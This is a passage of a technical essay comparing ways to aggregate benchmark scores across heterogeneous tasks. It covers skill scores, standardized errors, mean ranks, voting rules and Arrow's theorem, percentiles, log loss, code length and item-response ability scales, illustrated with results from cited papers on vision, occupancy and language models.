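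The scale is also lopsided, because a skill score can't exceed 100% but has no natural lower limit. Halving the error gives +50%, while doubling it gives −100%. On filling gaps in sleep data, the methods that always guess the same value score −380.7%, so their error is typically 4.8 times that of the reference, which repeats the last recorded value. Sleep is a yes-or-no signal that the benchmark scores by AUROC, and a constant guess gets 0.5. If the error is again one minus the score, the reference typically has an error of about 0.10, or an AUROC of about 0.90. Comparing AUROCs instead of errors would make the constant guess only 44% worse than the reference. Averaging skill scores directly across tasks would let one such failure dominate, so the error ratios have to be averaged instead.

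### Standardized log errors

The last method also starts from ratios. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained models on signals from the optical pulse sensors found in smartwatches and hospitals. In the more detailed part of the study, 45 of the 51 tasks are regressions, with targets such as heart rate in beats per minute and heart-signal intervals in milliseconds. To avoid averaging errors in different units, Kataria, Wu and colleagues take the logarithm of each error and normalize it within its task.

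A standard way to do this subtracts the mean $\mu_t$ of the log errors of all the models on task $t$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_t$:

$$z_{tj}=-\frac{\log E_{tj}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

A positive score means the model's error is smaller than is typical for the pool. Changing the unit adds the same constant to every log error, and the subtraction removes it. Without the division, averaging over tasks would rank the models exactly as the geometric mean of their errors does, so the pool would not affect the order.

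Dividing by the standard deviation gives every task the same spread, so the result depends on the pool again. When the pool is the baseline, X and Y, X and Y tie at 0.47. X's 2% reduction in segmentation errors counts as much as Y's 15% reduction in retrieval errors, because each is the only difference in its column. As in the min-max example, adding the first weak model puts Y ahead, and adding the second puts X ahead.

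Standardizing makes sense if the spread of the models' scores on a task mostly reflects how easy it is to make progress there. A 2% reduction may be a real achievement on a task where no other model has made progress. But if the models differ only by chance, dividing by the spread enlarges those random differences until they count as much as real differences on another task.

Kataria and colleagues also compare four families of models in a chart of seven qualities, including average performance and how well the models transfer to new datasets. For the regression tasks, they min-max scale each quality across the four families. The weakest family on each quality therefore always appears at 0 and the strongest at 1, whether their errors differ by 1% or 50%.

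## Do ranks or votes avoid the problem?

Every method of rescaling sets an exchange rate between points on different tasks. An evaluator can avoid choosing one by keeping only the order of the models on each task. That order doesn't depend on the units or on whether the score counts successes or errors. But it contains less information than the scores, and there is more than one way to combine the orders from several tasks.

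### Mean rank

The simplest method is to average each model's rank over the tasks. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for six vision models, which see one pair of input and output images as an example of a task and must then perform that task on a new image. The 12 tasks use IoU, mAP, RMSE and several measures of image similarity. SD-VICL has the best mean rank, followed by LVM, Painter, MAE-VQGAN and DeLVM. PromptDiffusion has the worst, below a baseline that just copies the example's output.

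The errors on one of these tasks, depth estimation, give the following ranks:

| Model | RMSE, indoor images | Rank | RMSE, underwater images | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VICL | 1.48 | 1 | 2.28 | 4 |
| Copying baseline | 1.60 | 2 | 1.64 | 1 |
| MAE-VQGAN | 1.75 | 3 | 2.16 | 2.5 |
| Painter | 2.70 | 4 | 3.58 | 6 |
| LVM | 2.73 | 5 | 4.34 | 7 |
| PromptDiffusion | 2.76 | 6 | 2.16 | 2.5 |
| DeLVM | 3.10 | 7 | 2.87 | 5 |

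On the indoor images, MAE-VQGAN's error is 0.95 lower than Painter's, and Painter's is 0.03 lower than LVM's, but each gap counts as one place in the ranking. Halady and colleagues conclude that no model coherently solves depth estimation, yet the task counts as much towards the final ranking as any other.

When scores are close, ranks can also depend on chance. Suppose two models would each put the right item first for 60% of queries in the long run. On a test of 1,000 queries, their scores will usually differ by a point or two through luck, which puts one a full place below the other. If five models are equally good, the luckiest finishes four places above the unluckiest. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, derives how much the rankings from two independent benchmarks of the same size should disagree. The expected disagreement shrinks exponentially as the number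 of datasets grows, at a rate that depends only on the two models hardest to tell apart.

In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) use mean ranks to compare backbones for 3D medical scans. They rank the models on each metric, average those ranks within a dataset and rank the models again, so that each dataset contributes one rank per model. They then average these ranks across datasets with equal weight. This prevents datasets with more patients, wider metric ranges or larger score differences from dominating. Each type of task has its own ranking. A single mean over all 49 datasets would have given segmentation, which has 34 of them, more than two thirds of the weight.

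For classification, the mean score and the mean rank put different backbones first:

| Backbone | Mean AUROC, 8 datasets | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| CTFM | 0.749 | 3.63 |
| nnFoundation, transformer version | 0.748 | 2.63 |
| VISTA3D | 0.744 | 4.06 |
| CURIA | 0.739 | 3.81 |

CTFM is ahead by 0.001 in AUROC but behind by a full place in mean rank. Part of this discrepancy may come from AUPRC, which also counts towards the ranks. When Harsy and colleagues resampled the patients 1,000 times, the differences in mean rank between these four backbones were within the confidence intervals. The resampling kept the eight datasets fixed, so the intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of datasets.

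### The effect of other models

Models X and Y from the previous section's example tie on depth, so only two tasks separate them. X has an mIoU of 12% and a recall@1 of 60%, while Y has 10% and 66%. Each wins one task. As with min-max scaling, adding a third model can change which of them is ahead:

| Models compared | Mean rank of X | Mean rank of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X, Y and a model with mIoU 11%, recall 59% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
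| X, Y and a model with mIoU 9%, recall 63% | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The model in the second row scores below X and above Y on mIoU, and below both on recall, so it moves Y down one place on mIoU and leaves X's ranks unchanged. Nobody would choose either of the added models, because the second-row model is worse than X on both tasks and the third-row model is worse than Y on both.

A developer could exploit this by entering slightly weaker copies of a model. If $c$ copies of X rank just below X on both tasks, X's mean rank stays at 1.5 and Y's becomes $(c+3)/2$. With three copies, Y's mean rank is 3.

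In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in results from HELM, a project that tests language models by several criteria. They ranked 15 older models on MMLU's world history questions by accuracy, speed and length of output, then averaged the three ranks. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others and finished last overall, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's speed rank. Adding one model caused a similar reversal in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

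### Borda counts and pairwise wins

Voting theory offers many other ways to combine rankings, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. In a Borda count over $m$ models, a model gets $m$ minus its rank in points on each task, from $m-1$ for the best to 0 for the worst. The Borda count therefore orders models exactly as mean rank does. The mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks, also gives the same order.

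In a Borda count, moving from tenth to ninth is worth as much as moving from second to first. Other rules space the points differently. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. The Dowdall rule gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the same values as reciprocal rank in retrieval, so the dispute about the spacing of retrieval scores applies here too.

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and picks the one that does better on more tasks. As *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out, adding or removing other models can't change a pair's result. With only two tasks, X and Y tie regardless of which other models are in the table.

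However, majorities can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues give this example from the MMLU questions on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

If shorter times and outputs are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A search using different combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

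Several rules turn pairwise results into a ranking even when there is a cycle. The Copeland rule scores each model by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. Minimax ranks models by their worst defeat, measured by the number of tasks on which the rival did better. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) defines a consensus ranking as the order that disagrees with the tasks' rankings on the fewest pairs. None of these rules produces a winner in the formal logic example. Three orders tie as the consensus, and each contradicts four of the nine pairwise comparisons.

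Copeland and minimax also bring back some dependence on other models. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured it on GLUE, an older collection of language tasks with results for 30 systems. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a newcomer changed the existing order. The results are averages of 50 runs:

| Rule | Changes of order | Ties in the full ranking |
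|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 0 |

The mean score is perfectly stable because it uses only a system's own results. Minimax and plurality are fairly stable but leave most of the systems tied, so they are better for picking a winner than for ranking all the systems. When Rofin and colleagues replaced the mean score with other rules, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. It came second under plurality and Dowdall because people had the best score on several tasks.

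### Arrow's theorem

All these voting rules have some defect, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 explains why. A method for combining rankings might reasonably meet five conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always produces a complete order without cycles.
3. If every task ranks A above B, the overall order does too.
4. The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B, and not on any other model.
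5. No single task always determines the overall order.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all five conditions when there are at least three models and more than one task. The proof applies to ordered lists, whether people or tasks produce them. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) states the theorem for benchmarks. Mean rank fails the fourth condition, pairwise majority fails the second, and ranking models by one chosen task fails the fifth.

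The theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the sizes of the differences as well as the order. But averaging again requires exchange rates between tasks, and Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with a much wider range of scores than the rest can almost determine the result by itself.

### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem shows that failures must be possible, but not how serious they are on real benchmarks. To study this, Zhang and Hardt defined two measures. Diversity is the extent to which tasks disagree about the order of the models. If $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over $n$ tasks and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums over $m$ models, then

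$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}.$$

The diversity is 0 if all tasks give the same order and close to 1 if their orders are unrelated. For X, Y and the model with an mIoU of 11%, the rank sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the diversity is 0.75.

Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after a change that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that use win rates, the change is adding other models. For benchmarks that average scores, it is changing a task in a way that keeps the models in the same order, such as replacing some labels with random ones. This reduces the task's influence on the average, as the noisy labels did in the previous section. For example, X and Y average 36 and 38 over mIoU and recall, so Y leads. If three quarters of the retrieval labels were random, recall would fall to about 15% for X and 16.5% for Y, and X would lead with an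 average of 13.5 to Y's 13.25.

The study measured seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, covering language and vision. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. One task repeated many times would have no diversity and no sensitivity, while a set of random rankings would have the most of both. No real benchmark was less sensitive than a straight line between these two extremes would predict for its diversity.

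This is only an empirical pattern in 18 benchmarks, and the sensitivity figures describe the worst changes a search could find, not typical ones. Still, it is a problem for tables that mix very different tasks. In the *nnFoundation* results, the convolutional backbone is best at segmentation and the transformer is best at classification, retrieval and report writing. Such differences between tasks make a benchmark more informative, but they also make a single overall ranking more fragile.

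### When votes give a consistent order

Arrow's first condition requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings may have more structure. Gordienko and colleagues tested three kinds of structure, using the metrics on each MMLU subject as the voters:

- The rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. On a line from small models to large ones, speed might favour the small end and accuracy a point near the large end.
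- They are group-separable if every set of three or more models splits into two groups, with each metric ranking one whole group above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- They are close to a consensus if any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

Each condition guarantees that pairwise majority has no cycles, although the first two do so only when the number of metrics is odd. Pairwise majority then meets all of Arrow's conditions except the first.

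The tests covered 83 groups of models and 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 combinations. Rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 41% of combinations, group-separable in 35% and close to a consensus in 13%. At least one of these conditions held on all 57 subjects in 46%. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to give a consistent order, so voting succeeded more often than they held. It did so in 93.7% of cases on individual subjects, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. Cycles are rarer here than in the earlier search because most of these groups have only three to five models.

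With three metrics, the result depended heavily on which ones they were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.4% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.8% | 53.6% | 80.8% |

The accuracy metrics are all variants of exact match. In the second row, two nearly identical metrics can outvote the efficiency metric on almost every pair, so the consistent order is close to a ranking by accuracy alone. Voting works best when the metrics measure the same thing, but an evaluator needs it least in that case. A table with segmentation, forecasting and retrieval is more like the last row.

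Results on OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, were less orderly. Only 4 of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, though 40 still had a consistent majority order. On another 21, one model beat every other model even though the full ranking contained a cycle. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This narrowed the choice on 18 of them.

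An evaluator can also leave some pairs of models unranked. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) rank one training algorithm above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. This rule places the larger UniLION above the lightweight one but leaves X and Y unranked. It needs no exchange rate, and other entrants don't affect how two models compare, but with many tasks it may leave most pairs unranked.

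### Percentiles and stated preferences

Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025), in *COPA*, keep the ranks but let users say how much each criterion matters. They replace every result with a percentile among the models considered. If $y_{ik}$ is the error or cost of model $i$ on criterion $k$ and there are $N$ models, the percentile is the share of models that do better:

$$u_{ik}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\,y_{jk}<y_{ik}\,].$$

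A user then chooses weights $w_k$ that add up to 1 and a number $p\ge1$, and picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\left(\sum_k (w_k u_{ik})^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is a weighted mean rank, so a good result can make up for a bad one. As $p$ grows, the worst weighted percentile counts for more, and in the limit it alone determines the score. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, being in the top 25% on the first criterion counts the same as being in the top 75% on the second.

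Their main example uses 2,148 language models from a public leaderboard. A user wants a high average score on six tests and low carbon emissions from running the model, and gives the two goals equal weight. Four methods select four different models:

| Method | Selected model is based on | Score | Position on score | CO₂ | Position on CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw values | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 | top 0.9% | 3.53 kg | top 86.8% |
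| Values divided by the maximum | GPT-2 | 6.0 | top 90.9% | 0.04 kg | top 0.05% |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | top 7.2% | 0.62 kg | top 20.9% |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | top 17.3% | 0.60 kg | top 18.2% |

The first two methods pick extreme models even though the weights are equal. The analytic hierarchy process, an older decision method, picks a balanced one, but Javaloy and colleagues object that it selects only a few different models as the user changes the weights. COPA picks a model in about the top 18% on both goals.

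But many users with these goals would prefer the Falcon model, which scores 5.6 points higher and emits only 0.02 kg more. COPA doesn't select it because about 57 models have emissions between the two, which puts the Falcon model 2.7 percentage points behind on emissions. The choice also depends on $p$. COPA's selection wins when $p$ is very large because its worst percentile is lower, 18.2% against 20.9%. With $p=1$, the Falcon model would win because its average percentile is lower, 14.0% against 17.8%.

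Percentiles always run from 0 to just under 1, so no task can dominate the average through very large values, as can happen with relative gain. In another test, Javaloy and colleagues compared 14 ways of training one network on five tasks with images of digits. The average relative gain ranked the methods exactly as the error on a single task did, because the baseline's error on that task was almost zero and small changes became huge percentages. The method that came last under every version of COPA was third by relative gain.

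This makes the distributions of scores match, but it doesn't establish that equal steps are equally valuable. If $f_k(y)$ is the share of models per unit of score near $y$, a small change in score moves the percentile by about

$$\Delta u_k\approx f_k(y)\,\Delta y .$$

The exchange rate between two tasks is therefore the ratio of these densities. If 5% of models score within a particular one-point range of mIoU and 1% within a particular one-point range of recall, that point of mIoU counts five times as much as that point of recall. As with standardized scores, the extra credit is reasonable if progress in that range is difficult, but models may also cluster there because many people uploaded versions of the same network.

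Percentiles also require a large and fairly representative collection of models. If the models are a random sample from a wider population, the standard error of a percentile near the middle is $0.5/\sqrt N$, which is about 1 percentage point for the 2,148 language models but 19 points for a table of seven backbones.

Percentiles let us compare how unusual results are among the available models. This helps in choosing from a large collection, but not in deciding whether any of the models is good enough. A depth model in the top 1% could still be too inaccurate for a car to brake safely. Javaloy and colleagues acknowledge that ranks discard the size of differences, and they advise users to check the original values before deciding.

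## Is there a unit that all the tasks could share?

A percentile ranks a model against other models, so it changes when those models change. A shared unit would mean the same thing on every task, as a metre does for anything it measures. For tables that mix occupancy, regression and retrieval, the main candidates are bits of log loss, the amount of labelled data that a head needs, and a model's ability estimated from many results.

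### Log loss

Log loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that any head gave to the outcome that occurred. A language model's loss on a token is calculated the same way. Log loss is in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain that the total in bits is also the length of the message needed to tell someone the true labels if the sender and receiver have the same inputs and the same head, so a better head makes the message shorter.

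| Task | What the head has to provide | Loss for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | a probability for each class in each voxel | $-\ln$ of the true class's probability |
| Depth or height | a probability density over distances | $-\ln$ of the density at the true distance |
| Retrieval | a probability for each item in the gallery | $-\ln$ of the correct item's probability |

For regression, the loss depends on the unit of the target. Suppose a head predicts a bell curve whose width matches its actual errors. Its average loss is then $\ln(\mathrm{RMSE})+1.42$ nats. For the two forest-height models from the section on regression, this gives:

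| Height RMSE | Log loss, heights in metres | Log loss, heights in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.52 | 7.12 |
| 4 m | 2.81 | 7.41 |

Changing the unit from metres to centimetres divides the density by 100, so every loss rises by $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats. The gap between the models stays at 0.29 nats, which is $\ln(4/3)$. A single regression loss therefore has no fixed zero, but the difference between two models' losses doesn't depend on the unit.

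### Nats per what?

The size of a gain in nats still depends on the prediction unit. An occupancy grid of 200 × 200 × 16 has 640,000 voxels. If a new backbone reduces the loss by an average of 0.01 nats per voxel, and we treat the voxels as independent, the gain for the whole scene is 6,400 nats.

In retrieval, guessing gives each of 1,000 items a probability of 1/1,000, for a loss of $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. Loss can't be below zero, so a model can gain at most 6.9 nats over chance on one query. The small occupancy improvement is more than 900 times as large as the gain from perfect retrieval on one query if occupancy is measured per scene, but only about 1/690 as large if it is measured per voxel.

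Both calculations use nats correctly, and the definition of log loss doesn't favour either one. Halving the width of the voxels would multiply their number by eight, while making the gallery ten times as large would raise the retrieval limit by only 2.3 nats. *ISBC* (2026), a method for compressing text embeddings, avoids some of this ambiguity by stating its results in bits per document. It reports that when a head predicts a document's topic, the loss is 0.242 bits per document higher with a 16-bit code than with the original embedding, and 0.163 bits higher with a 32-bit code.

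The independence assumption also inflates the total for a scene. Suppose a lorry either fills 100 voxels or isn't there, with equal probability. A head that gives each of those voxels a 50% chance of being full has a loss of 100 bits, although the only uncertainty is whether the lorry is there. A head that predicted all the voxels jointly would have a loss of one bit.

### Heads without usable probabilities

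Log loss needs a probability or a density, and many heads don't output either. A regression head usually outputs a single number. A retrieval system outputs similarity scores $s_i$, which can be turned into probabilities with $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, much as *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) does for its training loss. But doubling all the scores would then change the probabilities without changing the ranking.

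Occupancy heads normally calculate class probabilities, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *ReliOcc* that the standard metrics, IoU and mIoU, use only the most probable class in each voxel. They also found that the sparse output of one model, SCPNet, contains no confidence for empty voxels.

Even where probabilities exist, they can be badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the head is right. Wang and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for ten occupancy models. SSCNet, which uses laser scans, and SGN, which uses cameras, have similar mIoU (16.4% and 15.5%), but their calibration errors are 1.6% and 5.7%. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *VoxSAOR* that most occupancy methods still don't model uncertainty from hidden or ambiguous parts of a scene.

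Log loss punishes overconfidence severely. If a head chooses between two classes, is right 90% of the time and always claims to be 99.9% sure, its average loss is

$$0.9\times(-\ln 0.999)+0.1\times(-\ln 0.001)=0.69,$$

the same as that of a coin toss. Rescaling its confidence to 90% would cut the loss to 0.33 without changing a single answer. A table of log losses could therefore rank backbones partly by how carefully someone had calibrated the heads.

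Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked 152 papers on pretrained models for satellite and aerial images and found no calibration metric in any of them. They then tested 16 frozen backbones. On two datasets where every backbone received the same colour images, calibration error was about 0.02 both for backbones pretrained on satellite or aerial images and for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under simulated heavy cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.25 for the photograph group. Rescaling the confidence with held-out clean images did not fix this.

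Calibration also depends on the prediction unit. In *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (2023), correcting pixel probabilities barely improved the calibration of the voxels the system built from them.

### How much data a head needs

Another approach is to ask how easily a head can learn the task from the backbone's features. Voita and Titov measure this with an online code:

1. Send the first block of labels with a code that treats all $K$ classes as equally likely.
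2. Train a head on that block, and use its probabilities to encode the next block.
3. Retrain the head on everything sent so far, encode the next block, and continue to the end of the dataset.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1,\dots,t_S$ and $p_i$ is the head trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length in bits is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_j\mid x_j).$$

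A head that learns quickly saves bits early, so the total reflects both how good the head becomes and how many examples it needs to get there.

Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo, an early pretrained language model. They trained one head to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they trained another to predict tags they had assigned to each word at random, which it could only memorise.

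| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

Judged by accuracy, layer 0 encodes the random tags better than the real ones. Code length reverses this ranking, which makes more sense because memorising the random tags took far more data. Code length also distinguishes layers 1 and 2, which have almost the same accuracy on real tags.

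But code length grows with the dataset, and the order of two backbones can change as the dataset grows. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* by plotting a head's loss against the number of labelled examples. In a simplified version of one of their examples, there are two equally common classes. Backbone A's features include a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time, so its head has a loss of 0.33 nats from the start and never improves. Backbone B's head can only guess, with a loss of 0.69 nats, until it has seen 1,000 examples, after which it makes no mistakes.

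| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Code length for 1,000 labels | 325 nats | 693 nats |
| Code length for 3,000 labels | 975 nats | 693 nats |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.4 | almost none | 1,000 |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 | never gets there | 1,000 |

Whitney and colleagues prefer measures like those in the last two rows, in which the user says in advance what loss $\varepsilon$ would be good enough. They also propose the surplus description length, which adds up the loss above that level. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ examples, it is

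$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\bigl(L(i)-\varepsilon,\,0\bigr).$$

For a target of 0.1, this is 593 nats for B and infinite for A. The result no longer depends on the size of the test collection, but it does depend on the target, and the table shows that the choice of target can change which backbone does better.

Counting labels has a practical advantage over log loss, because the target can be in any metric and the heads don't have to output probabilities. An evaluator could measure how many labelled scenes a head needs to reach an mIoU of 40%, or how many labelled images it needs to reach a depth error of 0.4 m. Dividing one backbone's count by another's gives a ratio with no unit, such as one half on the first task and two thirds on the second. But these ratios would probably change with the targets and the design of the head.

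Labels for different tasks aren't interchangeable. One labelled laser scan can supply hundreds of thousands of voxel labels, while a retrieval label may be a single pair of matching photographs. Someone who pays for annotation could convert both into hours or money, which would give them a common unit for their own costs.

Researchers still use code lengths, mostly to compare features for one kind of task. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to the forecasting model Chronos, again with random labels as a check. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) isolates the part of the code that describes the trained model by counting only the loss above its final level in training.

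The estimates are more reliable for ranking than for exact comparison. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) generated labels from sources that contained 4, 64, 128, 256 or 512 bits of information. The code lengths ranked the five sources correctly but were 1.1 to 3.5 times the true values. With errors that large, one task's code might be twice as long as another's even if the task doesn't need more information.

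### Ability on a fitted scale

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of results. With models in place of students and benchmarks in place of questions, the basic equation is

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known scores. Two models' abilities can be compared even if the models share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

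The best-known current case is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty:

| ECI of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
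| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A 20-point gain on WeirdML and a 47-point gain on ARC-AGI therefore both correspond to ten points of ability. This conversion rate comes from the data rather than from a formula chosen in advance.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by the same constant. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used a different scale, on which GPT-5 had an ability of about 2.65.

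The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more serious objection, that the sizes of the gaps depend on the assumed curve. On the logistic curve in the equation, going from 99% to 99.9% takes half as much ability as going from 50% to 99%. On a curve based on the normal distribution, it takes a third as much. Both curves are S-shaped, and benchmark data may not show clearly which is right. The essay concedes that the choice makes little difference to the broad picture for language models.

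The choice of benchmarks also affects the fit. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves is nearly the same as doubling its weight. Entering UniLION's RayIoU separately at 1, 2 and 4 m would similarly give occupancy more influence.

The equation predicts scores between 0 and 1, so a regression error such as RMSE has to be converted to that range first, which again requires choosing reference points. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which tests AI agents on computer science problems, adapts the ECI by using each run's margin over a human solution. This puts agents and tasks on one scale, but the difficulty estimates for individual tasks are too uncertain to rank them.

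### Does one ability drive all the tasks?

The equation gives each model a single ability. If that ability rises, the expected score must rise on every benchmark with a positive slope. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, and say they chose one for simplicity.

A shared unit works fairly well for language models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A weaker second component separates out models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, and Claude models score highest on it.

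The same article gives two possible explanations for the main component. One underlying ability might improve everything, or developers might be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar correlations, but in the second case the correlations could disappear for tasks that developers had neglected.

This evidence is only weakly relevant to occupancy, depth and image retrieval, because the benchmarks behind the ECI, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes them, cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

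In a closer test, *MTEB-BR* (2026) fitted the equation to 93 text-embedding models on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese, including retrieval, classification and clustering. The fitted abilities ranked the models almost exactly as their mean scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The rankings from individual tasks agreed much less with one another, and their rank correlations averaged 0.53 and ranged from −0.16 to 0.97.

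BERTimbau-large came third of the 93 models on classification, but it belongs to a group of four encoders without retrieval training that averaged 0.258 on retrieval and reranking, compared with 0.517 for general multilingual encoders. A single ability value can't describe a model like this, because a value high enough to explain its classification scores would predict retrieval scores that are much too high.

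Vision backbones provide stronger evidence against a single ability. *DINOv3* (2025) followed backbones through a long training run. Their accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, but their segmentation mIoU began to fall after about 200,000 steps, and for the largest backbone it ended below its early level. The two scores could not have moved in opposite directions if both measured a single ability. The developers restored the segmentation scores by adding a training objective that had little effect on most whole-image scores, which suggests that the two kinds of performance depend on partly separate properties of the features.

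There is also reason to expect this conflict between depth and retrieval, because landmark recognition benefits from features that stay the same whether the camera is near or far, while a depth head needs features that change with distance. A large backbone can encode both, so the tasks may still improve together when developers add data and parameters. Among backbones of similar size, though, a single shared ability seems implausible. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that even two local properties, how well features preserve appearance and how well they match corresponding points between views, can respond differently to the same change in training.

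An evaluator could fit several abilities instead of one. That would describe the backbones better, but each backbone would again have several numbers, and someone would have to decide how much each ability matters.

### Equal bits can have unequal value

Even a perfect common unit wouldn't measure how much each piece of information matters. One bit about whether a pedestrian is in the road and one bit about whether the kerb is concrete or stone are the same amount of information, but the first matters far more to a driver.

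The same problem arises within one task. Suppose a car brakes if the probability of an obstacle ahead is above 10%, and there really is an obstacle:

| Change in the probability of an obstacle | Gain in log loss | Does the car's action change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 2.30 nats | no |
| 9% to 11% | 0.20 nats | yes, it brakes |

The first improvement is more than eleven times as large in nats but makes no difference to the pedestrian. Log loss would still be useful to a developer who doesn't yet know what threshold the car will use, since a head with accurate probabilities works with many thresholds.

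Weighting errors by their consequences, as a company might do with its forecasts, would give a unit such as money, injuries or hours of work. But the consequences would differ between a carmaker and a photo library, so the same backbone would have a different total for each.

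## Do these choices change conclusions about real backbones?

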